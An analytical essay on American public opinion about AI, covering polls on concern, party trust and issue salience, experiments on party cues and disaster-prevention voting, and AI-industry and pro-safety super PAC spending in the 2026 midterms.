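An earlier poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* had a similar result, with six in ten registered voters saying the use of AI was moving too quickly. But in the Fox poll, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say this, while AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Fox asked about the use of AI and AP-NORC about its development, so it is hard to tell whether young people have changed their minds.

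About eight in ten adults, including most Republicans and most Democrats, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people would oppose that goal, and respondents could rate every goal on the list as very important, as many evidently did. About as many gave that rating to protecting workers, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about growth and competition with other countries. The two parties' voters might well have agreed less if AP-NORC had asked whether to slow AI down at the risk of falling behind China.

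"Human control" is also ambiguous. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey that tracks where people think AI should and shouldn't be used. Somebody who wants a bank employee rather than a program to decide on her mortgage favours human control, and so does somebody who fears that an AI system will escape from its developers and kill people. The two might want very different laws, but AP-NORC's question would not distinguish between them.

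The same problem affects general questions about regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 per cent of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. A party could reasonably conclude that regulation is popular, but not that people want limits on the most powerful models rather than, say, rules on privacy. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, voters were most negative about AI's effect on privacy, which 63 per cent thought it hurt and 13 per cent thought it helped. For job creation, the figures were 56 and 21 per cent.

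Surveys that isolate catastrophic risk are much rarer. One of the few is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), based on interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Separate questions covered the benefits and risks of advanced AI, how likely people thought it was and how soon they expected it, and who should govern its development. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable or never be built, while about 5 per cent wanted it developed as fast as possible.

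Those figures suggest broad support for caution about superhuman AI, a risk that other polls do not clearly separate from other AI risks. But the institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing and people who would never accept it. A party that proposed a permanent ban could not count on support from all of them.

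Pew asked its question about AI in daily life in 25 countries in the spring of 2025. In the median country, 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited. The United States was among the most worried countries, at 50 per cent, and South Korea was the least worried, at 16 per cent. American majorities are therefore a poor guide to concern elsewhere. The partisan trend may not hold in other countries either, since it depends on what the two American parties and one president have said.

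### Which party people trust on AI

Six American polls in 2026 asked which party was better on AI, and their results appear to differ widely. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted by Public Opinion Strategies and Hart Research from 27 February to 3 March, found that about a fifth preferred each party and a third preferred neither, according to Newsmax. In April, a Fox News poll found Democrats ahead by less than the margin of error. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) found an exact tie in June. In July, Pew Research Center's *Republican Party advantage on immigration narrows as public is divided* (2026) found that half of adults agreed with neither party. A New York Times and Siena University poll of voters from 8 to 13 September found Republicans two points ahead, according to Infobae. AP-NORC also conducted a poll that month.

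| Poll (2026) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Other answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 20 | 19 | 33 neither, 24 about the same |
| Fox News, April | 46 | 51 | None reported |
| YouGov, June | 17 | 17 | 32 about the same, 34 not sure |
| Pew Research Center, July | 23 | 22 | 51 neither |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 42 | 40 | None reported |
| AP-NORC, September | About 20 | About 20 | About 40 neither, nearly 20 both equally |

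The Republican share ranges from 17 to 46 per cent. Opinion probably did not swing that much in half a year. The shares are higher in the two polls that reported only the parties than in the four that also reported other answers.

An example shows how the September polls could both be right. Suppose 100 voters answer roughly as AP-NORC's respondents did. Twenty trust the Republicans more on AI, 20 trust the Democrats more, 40 trust neither and 20 trust both equally. A second pollster asks the same people to choose between the two parties. The 40 who had a preference repeat it. Of the other 60, 22 say Republicans, 20 say Democrats and 18 still decline to choose. The result is 42 to 40, as in the Times/Siena poll, though nobody has changed their mind. About half of each party's total comes from people who expressed no preference to the first pollster.

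People who have to choose between the two parties presumably pick the one they usually support. When Fox reported only the two parties, 84 per cent of Republicans picked their own. AP-NORC found that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten thought neither was. A question with more options therefore better shows whether voters think either party would handle AI better, because a two-way question measures a good deal of general party loyalty.

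Leaving out a middle option also affects poll results on views of AI itself. Fox found that 43 per cent of voters viewed AI favourably and 54 per cent unfavourably. NBC found 26 per cent positive and 46 per cent negative, with more than a quarter of voters on neither side.

Pew's survey is good evidence that general frustration with both parties does not explain why so many Americans side with neither on AI. In the survey, 51 per cent agreed with neither party on AI, compared with between 21 and 33 per cent on each of 11 other policy areas. YouGov asked about 28 issues. Only 34 per cent of people named a party as better on AI, while at least 51 per cent did so on every other issue, even corruption, which is awkward for both parties.

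It is less clear what people mean by "neither". Some dislike what both parties offer, and others do not know what either party thinks. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer, and 34 per cent chose it, the highest share for any of its issues. Pew's question had no such option and only 4 per cent skipped it, so a fair number of Pew's 51 per cent were probably unsure rather than hostile. In NBC's poll, a third of voters chose the answer that neither party was doing a good job, which is a more definite criticism.

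The difference affects how easily a party could take ownership of AI as an issue. A party might win over voters who don't know where it stands by taking a clear position and repeating it, but voters who distrust both parties would need to see some action first. Bill McInturff, one of NBC's pollsters, called the issue "up for grabs", which is fair, though it may end up belonging to neither party.

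The polls also measure different kinds of party advantage. NBC, Fox and YouGov asked which party would handle AI better, AP-NORC and Times/Siena asked about trust, and Pew asked which party people agreed with. Walgrave and colleagues warned about definitions that mix up such ideas. A voter could agree with the Democrats that AI needs stricter rules but doubt that they could write good ones. All six polls also asked about AI in general, so a voter who trusts Republicans to keep ahead of China, but trusts nobody to prevent a loss of control over AI, has to give a single answer.

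The Republicans' two-point lead in September was unusual, because Democrats led on every other issue in the Times/Siena poll, including immigration and the economy. It may also have been short-lived, because the interviews ended the day before Trump came out strongly against any regulation of AI. AP-NORC found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

### How much AI counts when people vote

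In the Times/Siena poll, less than 1 per cent of voters said AI or data centres would be the most important issue in deciding their vote. Seven weeks later, after the midterm elections, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres had been a major factor for more than half of voters in the network's exit poll. Campaigners could quote either figure, and both could be correct, because a voter can consider an issue a major factor without ranking it first.

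The September question made people choose one issue, while the exit poll let them call any number of issues a major factor. CBS News (2026) reports that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living. If both figures were 90 per cent, at least 80 per cent of voters must have named both issues. Suppose 55 per cent named data centres. At most 20 per cent of voters left out corruption or living costs, so at least 35 per cent must have named all three. The real overlap is probably larger. Most voters who called data centres a major factor therefore named at least two others, and many would have put one of those first.

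Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) makes the same point with a longer list of issues. In the autumn, 44 per cent of registered voters said that AI was very important to their vote, which placed it eleventh of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84 per cent. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter considered about eight of the issues very important. In Wlezien's model, the weights on a voter's issues must add up to 1, so a voter who gave eight issues equal weight and ignored the rest would give each a weight of 0.125.

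In Pew's ratings, AI was very important to 54 per cent of voters who supported Democratic candidates and 34 per cent of those who supported Republicans. The gap was much wider on environment and climate policy, which 66 per cent of Democratic voters and 15 per cent of Republican voters called very important.

The single-choice questions have their own distortions. In July Pew Research Center (2026) asked people which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Half the sample answered in their own words, and the other half chose from a list of five issues or wrote in another. Healthcare got 4 per cent in the first half and 19 per cent in the second, while the economy got 27 and 47 per cent. The two halves presumably had similar concerns, so the list itself must have reminded people of subjects they cared about. Technology and AI, which were not on the list, got 2 per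 cent from those answering in their own words.

Leaving AI off a list can therefore hide concern about it. CNN's exit poll asked voters for their top issue, and Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives the early results:

- the economy, 39 per cent
- democracy, 32 per cent
- immigration, 14 per cent
- health care, 8 per cent
- foreign policy, 4 per cent
- crime, 3 per cent

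These figures add up to 100, so AI was almost certainly not an option, and we can't tell from the poll how few people would have picked it. But including it probably would not have changed the results much. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) listed AI among 16 possible answers, and 1 per cent of voters chose it as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3 per cent as the second biggest.

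Echelon's question puts future dangers at a disadvantage, as did the older "most important problem" questions that Wlezien criticised. But the Times/Siena question was about people's votes, and still less than 1 per cent named AI. The finding that few people name AI as their top issue is therefore fairly solid, at least for 2026.

Exit polls from different networks should not count as independent confirmation of each other. *State level findings 2025 voter polls* explains that the polling firm SSRS interviewed voters jointly for the national news organisations at the 2025 state and local elections. It combined interviews at polling places with phone calls, texts, mailed invitations and online panels to reach people who vote early or by post. In 2026 CBS and CNN both reported 38 per cent approval for Trump, as one would expect if they shared interviews again.

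The exit poll's question about data centres also measured a different concern from "AI" in Pew's list. Most people who oppose data centres give reasons that have little to do with dangerous AI. In the Times/Siena poll, 61 per cent of voters opposed building them, including 75 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans. Almost a third of the opponents mentioned climate change, while only 18 per cent (about 11 per cent of all voters) expressed a general distrust of AI. One opponent mentioned the film *The Terminator*, which suggests that fear of losing control of AI plays some part.

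*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports similar results from August. In a sample of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent opposed data centres in their own communities. When asked for reasons, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned environmental damage, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Another 13 per cent distrusted AI or the industry.

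Views on AI and on local data centres are still connected. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. A data centre gives people with vague worries about AI something nearby to vote against, but they would not necessarily support remedies for catastrophic risk, such as compulsory testing of models.

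Opposition to data centres was also linked to plans to vote Democratic. In the August survey, 48 per cent of opponents planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25 per cent for the Republican. A link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest that the issue helped the Democrats win. That is possible, but they asked about data centres and votes at the same time, and some people may have turned against data centres because they already disliked Trump, who was promoting them.

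An issue can affect what candidates say even if almost no voters rank it first. In a Pew survey, 61 per cent of voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and only 8 per cent liked them. Forty-three per cent of all voters disliked them "a lot". Among Republican voters, 44 per cent disliked such leaders, 14 per cent liked them and 42 per cent did not mind either way. A Republican candidate who opposed a local data centre would therefore annoy few of his own voters and please many more. Neither party had an obvious electoral reason to defend data centres, whatever its donors thought.

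## Experiments on party cues and on voters' rewards for prevention

Between 2023 and 2026, liberal Democrats became more worried about AI and conservative Republicans became less worried. They may have been following their parties' leaders, but polls can't show this, because supporters of the two parties also differ in age, work and where they get their news. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they choose at random who hears what. Suppose they ask 1,000 Republicans about compulsory safety tests for AI, and tell a randomly chosen half that Republican leaders support the tests. Apart from chance differences, the two halves should otherwise be alike. If 60 per cent of the half who were told support the tests, compared with 50 per cent of the other half, the information probably caused the gap. With groups of this size, chance alone would seldom produce a gap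 of more than about six points.

In political science, a *party cue* is information about where a party or its leaders stand. In an American experiment from 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students a description of either a generous or a stringent welfare programme. Without a cue, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the stringent one. When Cohen also told them which party backed the programme, both groups largely followed their own party, whatever the programme contained.

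### Nanotechnology and cultural values

People can also divide over a technology without hearing from any party. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) describes a December 2006 survey of 1,862 American adults about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. More than 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. About 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the materials. Neither paragraph mentioned a party. Everyone then rated the technology from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

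The researchers also measured people's values. Individualists dislike restraints on markets and private choices, while communitarians are more suspicious of the pursuit of self-interest. The table gives average ratings.

| Group | Definition only | Definition, benefits and risks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 | +0.05 |
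| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |

The overall average hardly changed, from 2.66 to 2.65, but individualists and communitarians reacted to the same two paragraphs in opposite ways. Liberals and conservatives did too. Conservatives went from less favourable than liberals to more favourable, but the size of the gap stayed about the same. Republicans and Democrats moved 0.12 points apart, which was not statistically significant. These shifts are small on a scale that spans three points, and the informed group was too small for precise estimates.

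Some researchers had expected people to like nanotechnology more as they learned about it, because those who already knew something about it liked it more. Among people who had read only the definition, 81 per cent of those familiar with the technology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 per cent of those unfamiliar with it. But reading about it did not make unfamiliar people more favourable on average. Familiar people were also less worried about guns and mad cow disease, which knowing about nanotechnology can hardly explain. Kahan and colleagues think that individualism, among other things, led people both to read about the technology and to approve of it. The journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), also found no support for the idea that familiarity leads to approval.

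The experiment suggests that a party looking for a new issue may find voters already inclined to disagree about it. It does not test whether people follow their party, because participants received no party cues. Nanotechnology never became a major issue between the American parties, so a latent division among voters is evidently not enough to politicise a technology.

### Party cues on climate change and AI

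Republicans and Democrats divided over climate change, as they had over much other environmental policy. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who studied American news coverage of climate change, argue that Republicans became more sceptical partly in reaction to Democratic politicians, whose statements featured heavily in the news. They compared news coverage with opinion over time rather than running an experiment, so something else may have changed Republican opinion in the same years. If they are right, though, one party taking up a risk could make the other party's voters more sceptical of it.

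American politicians were slower to give voters cues about AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, found broad support in both parties for early AI policy, including some of the more controversial regulation. It attributes this partly to the lack of established party cues. It also lists developments that could divide the parties, such as competing definitions of the problem and disagreement over policy tools. Voters have also had trouble telling the parties apart on AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump, 24 per cent said "about the same" on AI regulation, the largest share for any policy area. A clear party cue might therefore affect opinions about AI more than opinions on an issue where people already know what their side thinks.

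To test the effect of party cues, researchers would need to vary who supports an AI policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment that varies the content of proposed rules, including whether they put people's safety or technological innovation first and whether they are national or international. Its hypotheses are that people will prefer international rules and rules that put safety first, and that the preference for safety will be stronger among those who see AI as a risk to society. The experiment can show which rules people like, but a rule's popularity may change once a party leader attacks it.

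Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied party identity in an experiment that was not about AI policy. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and discussed it briefly with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to the participant's own party or the other party, and told it to agree or disagree with the participant.

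Participants' positions on the issue did not measurably change, even when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, but their views of the parties did. Compared with talking to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, talking to an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced the gap between how warmly they felt towards the two parties by about 11 per cent. Talking to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party reduced it by about 7 per cent. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, only one effect was still statistically significant. People who had talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still thought that party was further from them on the issue.

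Participants had chosen issues they cared about, so their opinions were probably harder to move than opinions about an unfamiliar AI bill. An anonymous chatbot also has much less authority than a president. Neither this experiment nor the one on nanotechnology covered catastrophic AI risk, so they don't show whether many Republicans would come to support a limit on superintelligence if Trump did, or whether many Democrats would then turn against it.

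### Votes for disaster relief and preparedness

A politician who adopts a risk early may also want to know whether voters will reward her for preventing harm. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied this by comparing county-level results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in the three years before each election. That spending included relief after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness before one, such as flood control.

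Governments don't hand out this money at random, so Healy and Malhotra needed a way to separate its effect from other differences between counties. In simplified form, their model is

V = county + year + b₁D + b₂R + b₃P + b₄V₀

Here V is the percentage of a county's vote won by the president's party, and V₀ is its percentage at the previous election. D, R and P measure damage, relief and preparedness, each as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person. The county term removes lasting differences between counties, such as lying on a flood plain or usually voting Republican, and the year term removes anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. The model tests whether the president's party did better than expected in counties that had just received more money than usual.

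Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. The estimate for relief, b₂, was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would gain the party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. In a separate calculation, Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 per cent rise in all relief spending, about $122 million over four years, would gain about 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. The estimate for preparedness was −0.136, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero and significantly lower than the estimate for relief. Voters seemed to reward relief paid directly to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris.

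This might not matter much if preparedness were a waste of money. To estimate its value, Healy and Malhotra used a similar model to predict disaster damage from preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness, costing about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion in the three years before each of the last three elections, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences last for more than one election cycle but wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Assuming 6 per cent depreciation and 4 per cent interest a year, which compound to factors of about 1.26 and 1.17 over four years, the total value of a dollar is

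7.37 / (1.26 × 1.17 − 1) ≈ 15

The $15 figure is an average for past projects, so the next dollar will save less if governments choose the most urgent projects first. But from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness, so worthwhile preparedness projects probably remained.

The voting result is less certain than one from a randomised experiment would be. Counties received about 1.8 per cent more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party. The model controls for earlier votes, but it could still overestimate how much voters reward relief if presidents sent money to places where their support was already growing.

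Interest in prevention can rise after a disaster and then fade. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, 2 per cent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions were worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

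### Whether voters dislike prevention or fail to notice it

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters were interested only in disaster relief, not prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, reply that votes are a poor guide to what people want if voters don't know what the government has spent. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent would give prevention priority over relief and 20 per cent would do the opposite. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

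Gilens and colleagues also asked people how likely they would be to re-elect a hypothetical governor. Each person rated four records: more spending on prevention, no increase in prevention, more spending on relief, and no increase in relief. The researchers told them that any increase had required higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for her by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief. The result held when the researchers used only the first record each person rated, a check on whether seeing all four had prompted people to favour prevention to be consistent.

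Both studies could be right if far fewer voters know about prevention than about relief. Suppose a governor's prevention record gains her 10 points among voters who know about it, and her relief record gains her 3. If 5 per cent of voters know about the prevention and 60 per cent about the relief, prevention adds 0.5 points to her vote and relief adds 1.8. But Healy and Malhotra found no reward even for the largest preparedness projects, which people are presumably more likely to notice, so voters' ignorance of prevention may not be the whole explanation.

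Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) tested this in southern Malawi, which floods almost every year. In November 2018, 810 villagers each compared six pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament who had dealt with a flood. Hartmann randomly varied seven facts about each candidate, including whether he had worked hard on a preparedness plan and whether the plan had limited the damage. Villagers rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness. But they valued a successful preparedness plan about as much as effective relief, which Hartmann described to them as a donation to the village. Hartmann found no sign that they discounted preparedness because they suspected corruption.

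Governments have seldom had such clear proof to show voters, and recent studies of real programmes have mixed results. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) found that Mexico City neighbourhoods that received a programme to help households cope with water shortages gave more support to the party behind the programme than similar neighbourhoods without it. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found no overall gain for incumbents in California after the state temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires, though it found modest gains where insurance had previously suffered little disruption. The Mexican programme resembled the direct payments that American voters rewarded, because it gave households something they could use before the next shortage.

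Politicians may underestimate the demand for prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes Short as saying that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention. That advice is sensible for a governor who can make her record known, but riskier if her opponent will mention only the taxes that pay for prevention.

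### From one survey to years of party competition

A survey experiment can exaggerate a cue's effect because everyone in the treated group hears it. The hypothetical governors also had no positions on schools or crime, whereas voters weigh a real candidate's record on prevention alongside other issues. As a partial check against real votes, Gilens and colleagues found 11 prevention measures that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters approved nine of the 11 (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections. One more defeat would have lowered the rate for prevention measures to 73 per cent.

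Party competition can also have a larger effect than any experiment, because politicians repeat themselves for years and interest groups and donors respond to what they say. The gap between the American parties on the environment took more than four decades to reach its present size, a process no ten-minute survey could reproduce. But an effect that disappears within a month, like most of those Kim and colleagues found, will matter only if something keeps renewing it.

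Advocates of prevention also face counterarguments. Gilens and colleagues measured agreement with putting prevention first on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement averaged 0.80 among people who had read only arguments for prevention and 0.72 among those who had also read arguments for relief. The arguments for relief had no party label. If a party leader made them, support for prevention might fall further among that leader's followers, who would get a party cue as well as an argument.

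The disaster studies are also an uncertain guide to catastrophic AI risk, because they concern familiar dangers. In 95 per cent of Healy and Malhotra's observations, the county had suffered at least one damaging natural event in the previous three years. Hartmann told villagers that a flood had happened and whether the plan had worked. A politician who required safety tests for AI could not offer voters comparable evidence.

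## Campaign money and results in the 2026 US midterm elections

Voters may not reward politicians for preventing a disaster, but donors can fund campaigns for or against them. In the 2026 midterms, AI investors and employees of AI companies spent tens of millions of dollars on both sides through super PACs. These American political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

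### Fairshake and the crypto industry's example

The model for this spending was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake builds up a huge fund, uses it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred regulations, and gives money to allies in both parties. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, in 2024 and took credit almost immediately when he lost.

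Brown might have lost anyway, because Donald Trump carried Ohio easily that year. But other legislators could not be sure why Brown lost, which gave them a reason not to annoy the industry.

### The two AI networks and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and copied Fairshake closely. Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, is also a leader of the new group. The group wants light regulation of AI and a single federal law that would override stricter state laws. Its main committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Another committee, Building the Future, appeared in October to help candidates who favour data centres. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's spending tracker, lists the main donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave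 $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them.

Public First was founded a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. It wants stronger safeguards on AI and opposes preemption unless Congress passes adequate federal rules. A non-profit, Public First Action, funds three super PACs: one for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values) and a bipartisan one called Public First.

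Anthropic has a direct stake because it competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and investment, and the laws that Public First supports would regulate both companies. It gave Public First Action $20 million in both February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) states that the organisation cannot use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. Anthropic's employees gave to campaigns separately. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, contributed $1 million, and the donor list in Transformer's *Public First* (2026) shows that he and his colleagues provided about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million that the bipartisan super PAC had raised by the end of September.

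When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, it said the policies were not for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That is a fair point, but a company can gain from a rule it has to obey if complying costs its competitors more. The ban on using Anthropic's gifts in elections has a limited effect, because money for public education can free up other donations for campaigns. Leading the Future's donors have an equally obvious interest in lighter rules.

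Outsiders can't fully trace either side's money. According to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), about three-quarters of the $20.7 million that Public First's Democratic super PAC had raised came from Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future has a similar non-profit, Build American AI.

Both networks tried to find allies in each party, as the Anti-Saloon League once did, but the League told its supporters exactly why they should vote for a candidate. In the Texas primaries, The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI-funded advertisements that did not mention AI. If such an advertisement works, the candidate learns which donors helped her, but not whether her voters care about AI.

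### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. He was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, and Think Big spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary.

Groups that favoured regulation spent far more to help Bores. Jobs and Democracy alone spent $13 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bloomberg puts the Public First network's spending on him at $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million from all the pro-safety super PACs and $27 million from both sides.

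Bores lost on 23 June. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, he had 35 per cent and Micah Lasher, another assembly member, had 39.1 per cent (HR NEWS, 2026). Lasher had been the favourite from the start. New York's governor and the retiring congressman had endorsed him, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him.

The effect of the AI money is unclear. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the advertisements against Bores seem mainly to have made him better known in a crowded field. Without them he might have lost by more, or he might have won if Leading the Future had not spent its $8 million and his own supporters had still spent their money. Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either company and promised to pursue much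 the same regulation as Bores. Bores had written a law that the industry's donors disliked, but his defeat did not give them a congressman who disagreed with him about regulation.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning that it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to support those who did. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that the fight had a worse effect, because AI money tends to make every race it enters about AI. Leicht writes that congressional leaders have encouraged members to take no position on AI, and that some candidates now avoid the subject. If so, money meant to win the issue a party's support may be making politicians more reluctant to take it up.

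Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to donors' anger at the industry's attacks on candidates like Bores. Anthropic made its second gift three weeks later.

Leading the Future, by contrast, lost donors. OpenAI employees had objected to Brockman's support for the super PAC, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the dispute through internal messages. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the autumn he told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million he had promised, because the group had become "so much of a distraction". In October Ron Conway, the only prominent Democratic donor the group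 had named, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign in 2022

Donors concerned about catastrophic risk had already lost an expensive primary in May 2022, when Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness, ran for the Democratic nomination in a new congressional district in Oregon. Protect Our Future, a super PAC that said it wanted to elect people who would prevent pandemics, spent more than $10 million to support him. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

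Flynn came second with about 18 per cent of the vote, roughly half the share of the winner, Andrea Salinas. Protect Our Future spent more than $750 for each of his roughly 13,000 votes. Salinas was a state legislator with many local allies, while Flynn had never held office and few voters knew him. His rivals complained loudly about the outside money, which gave voters a reason to distrust him.

Flynn and Bores each lost to a candidate with less outside money but stronger local support. Bores came much closer to winning. He had already passed a law on his issue, and his opponents publicized it. No one spent millions attacking Flynn over his issue, pandemic prevention. The two races differed in many other ways, so we can't conclude from them that a legislative record or a rich opponent helps.

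Neither defeat shows that voters rejected the cause. Lasher shared much of Bores's programme, and Salinas did not campaign against pandemic prevention. Flynn's result is still discouraging for advocates of prevention, because he ran while Covid-19 was still killing Americans and the danger was very familiar. Voters may have agreed with him about pandemics but chosen someone else for other reasons, because a single vote has to cover every issue.

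### Who won in November

Bloomberg's count, published by NDTV Profit, shows that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won (85 per cent), as did 10 of the 17 Public First backed (59 per cent). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. In one, for a Senate seat in Mississippi, it had backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. The Associated Press called that race for her Democratic opponent, Scott Colom, on 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator* (2026). The other undecided race could raise Leading the Future's total to 42.

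These rates are weak evidence of influence, because a super PAC can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake's spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money went to losing candidates. It also failed to stop Brown, who won back a seat in the Senate although the crypto industry had spent $64 million against him.

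An invented example shows how little a win rate might reveal about Leading the Future. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates had safe seats and a 98 per cent chance of winning, with or without help. The other 8 were in difficult races, and its money raised their chances from 15 to 25 per cent. The expected number of winners is then

40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 = 41.2

Without the money, the network's expected number of wins would have been 40.4. The money would have added less than one seat and raised its expected win rate only from 84 to 86 per cent. If the network had stayed out of the safe seats and had the same effect on the difficult races, its expected win rate would have been 25 per cent. Public First's lower win rate may therefore mean only that it chose harder races.

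Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, only 31 per cent of it in competitive races. Sledge calculates that 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending over the whole year went to contested general election races.

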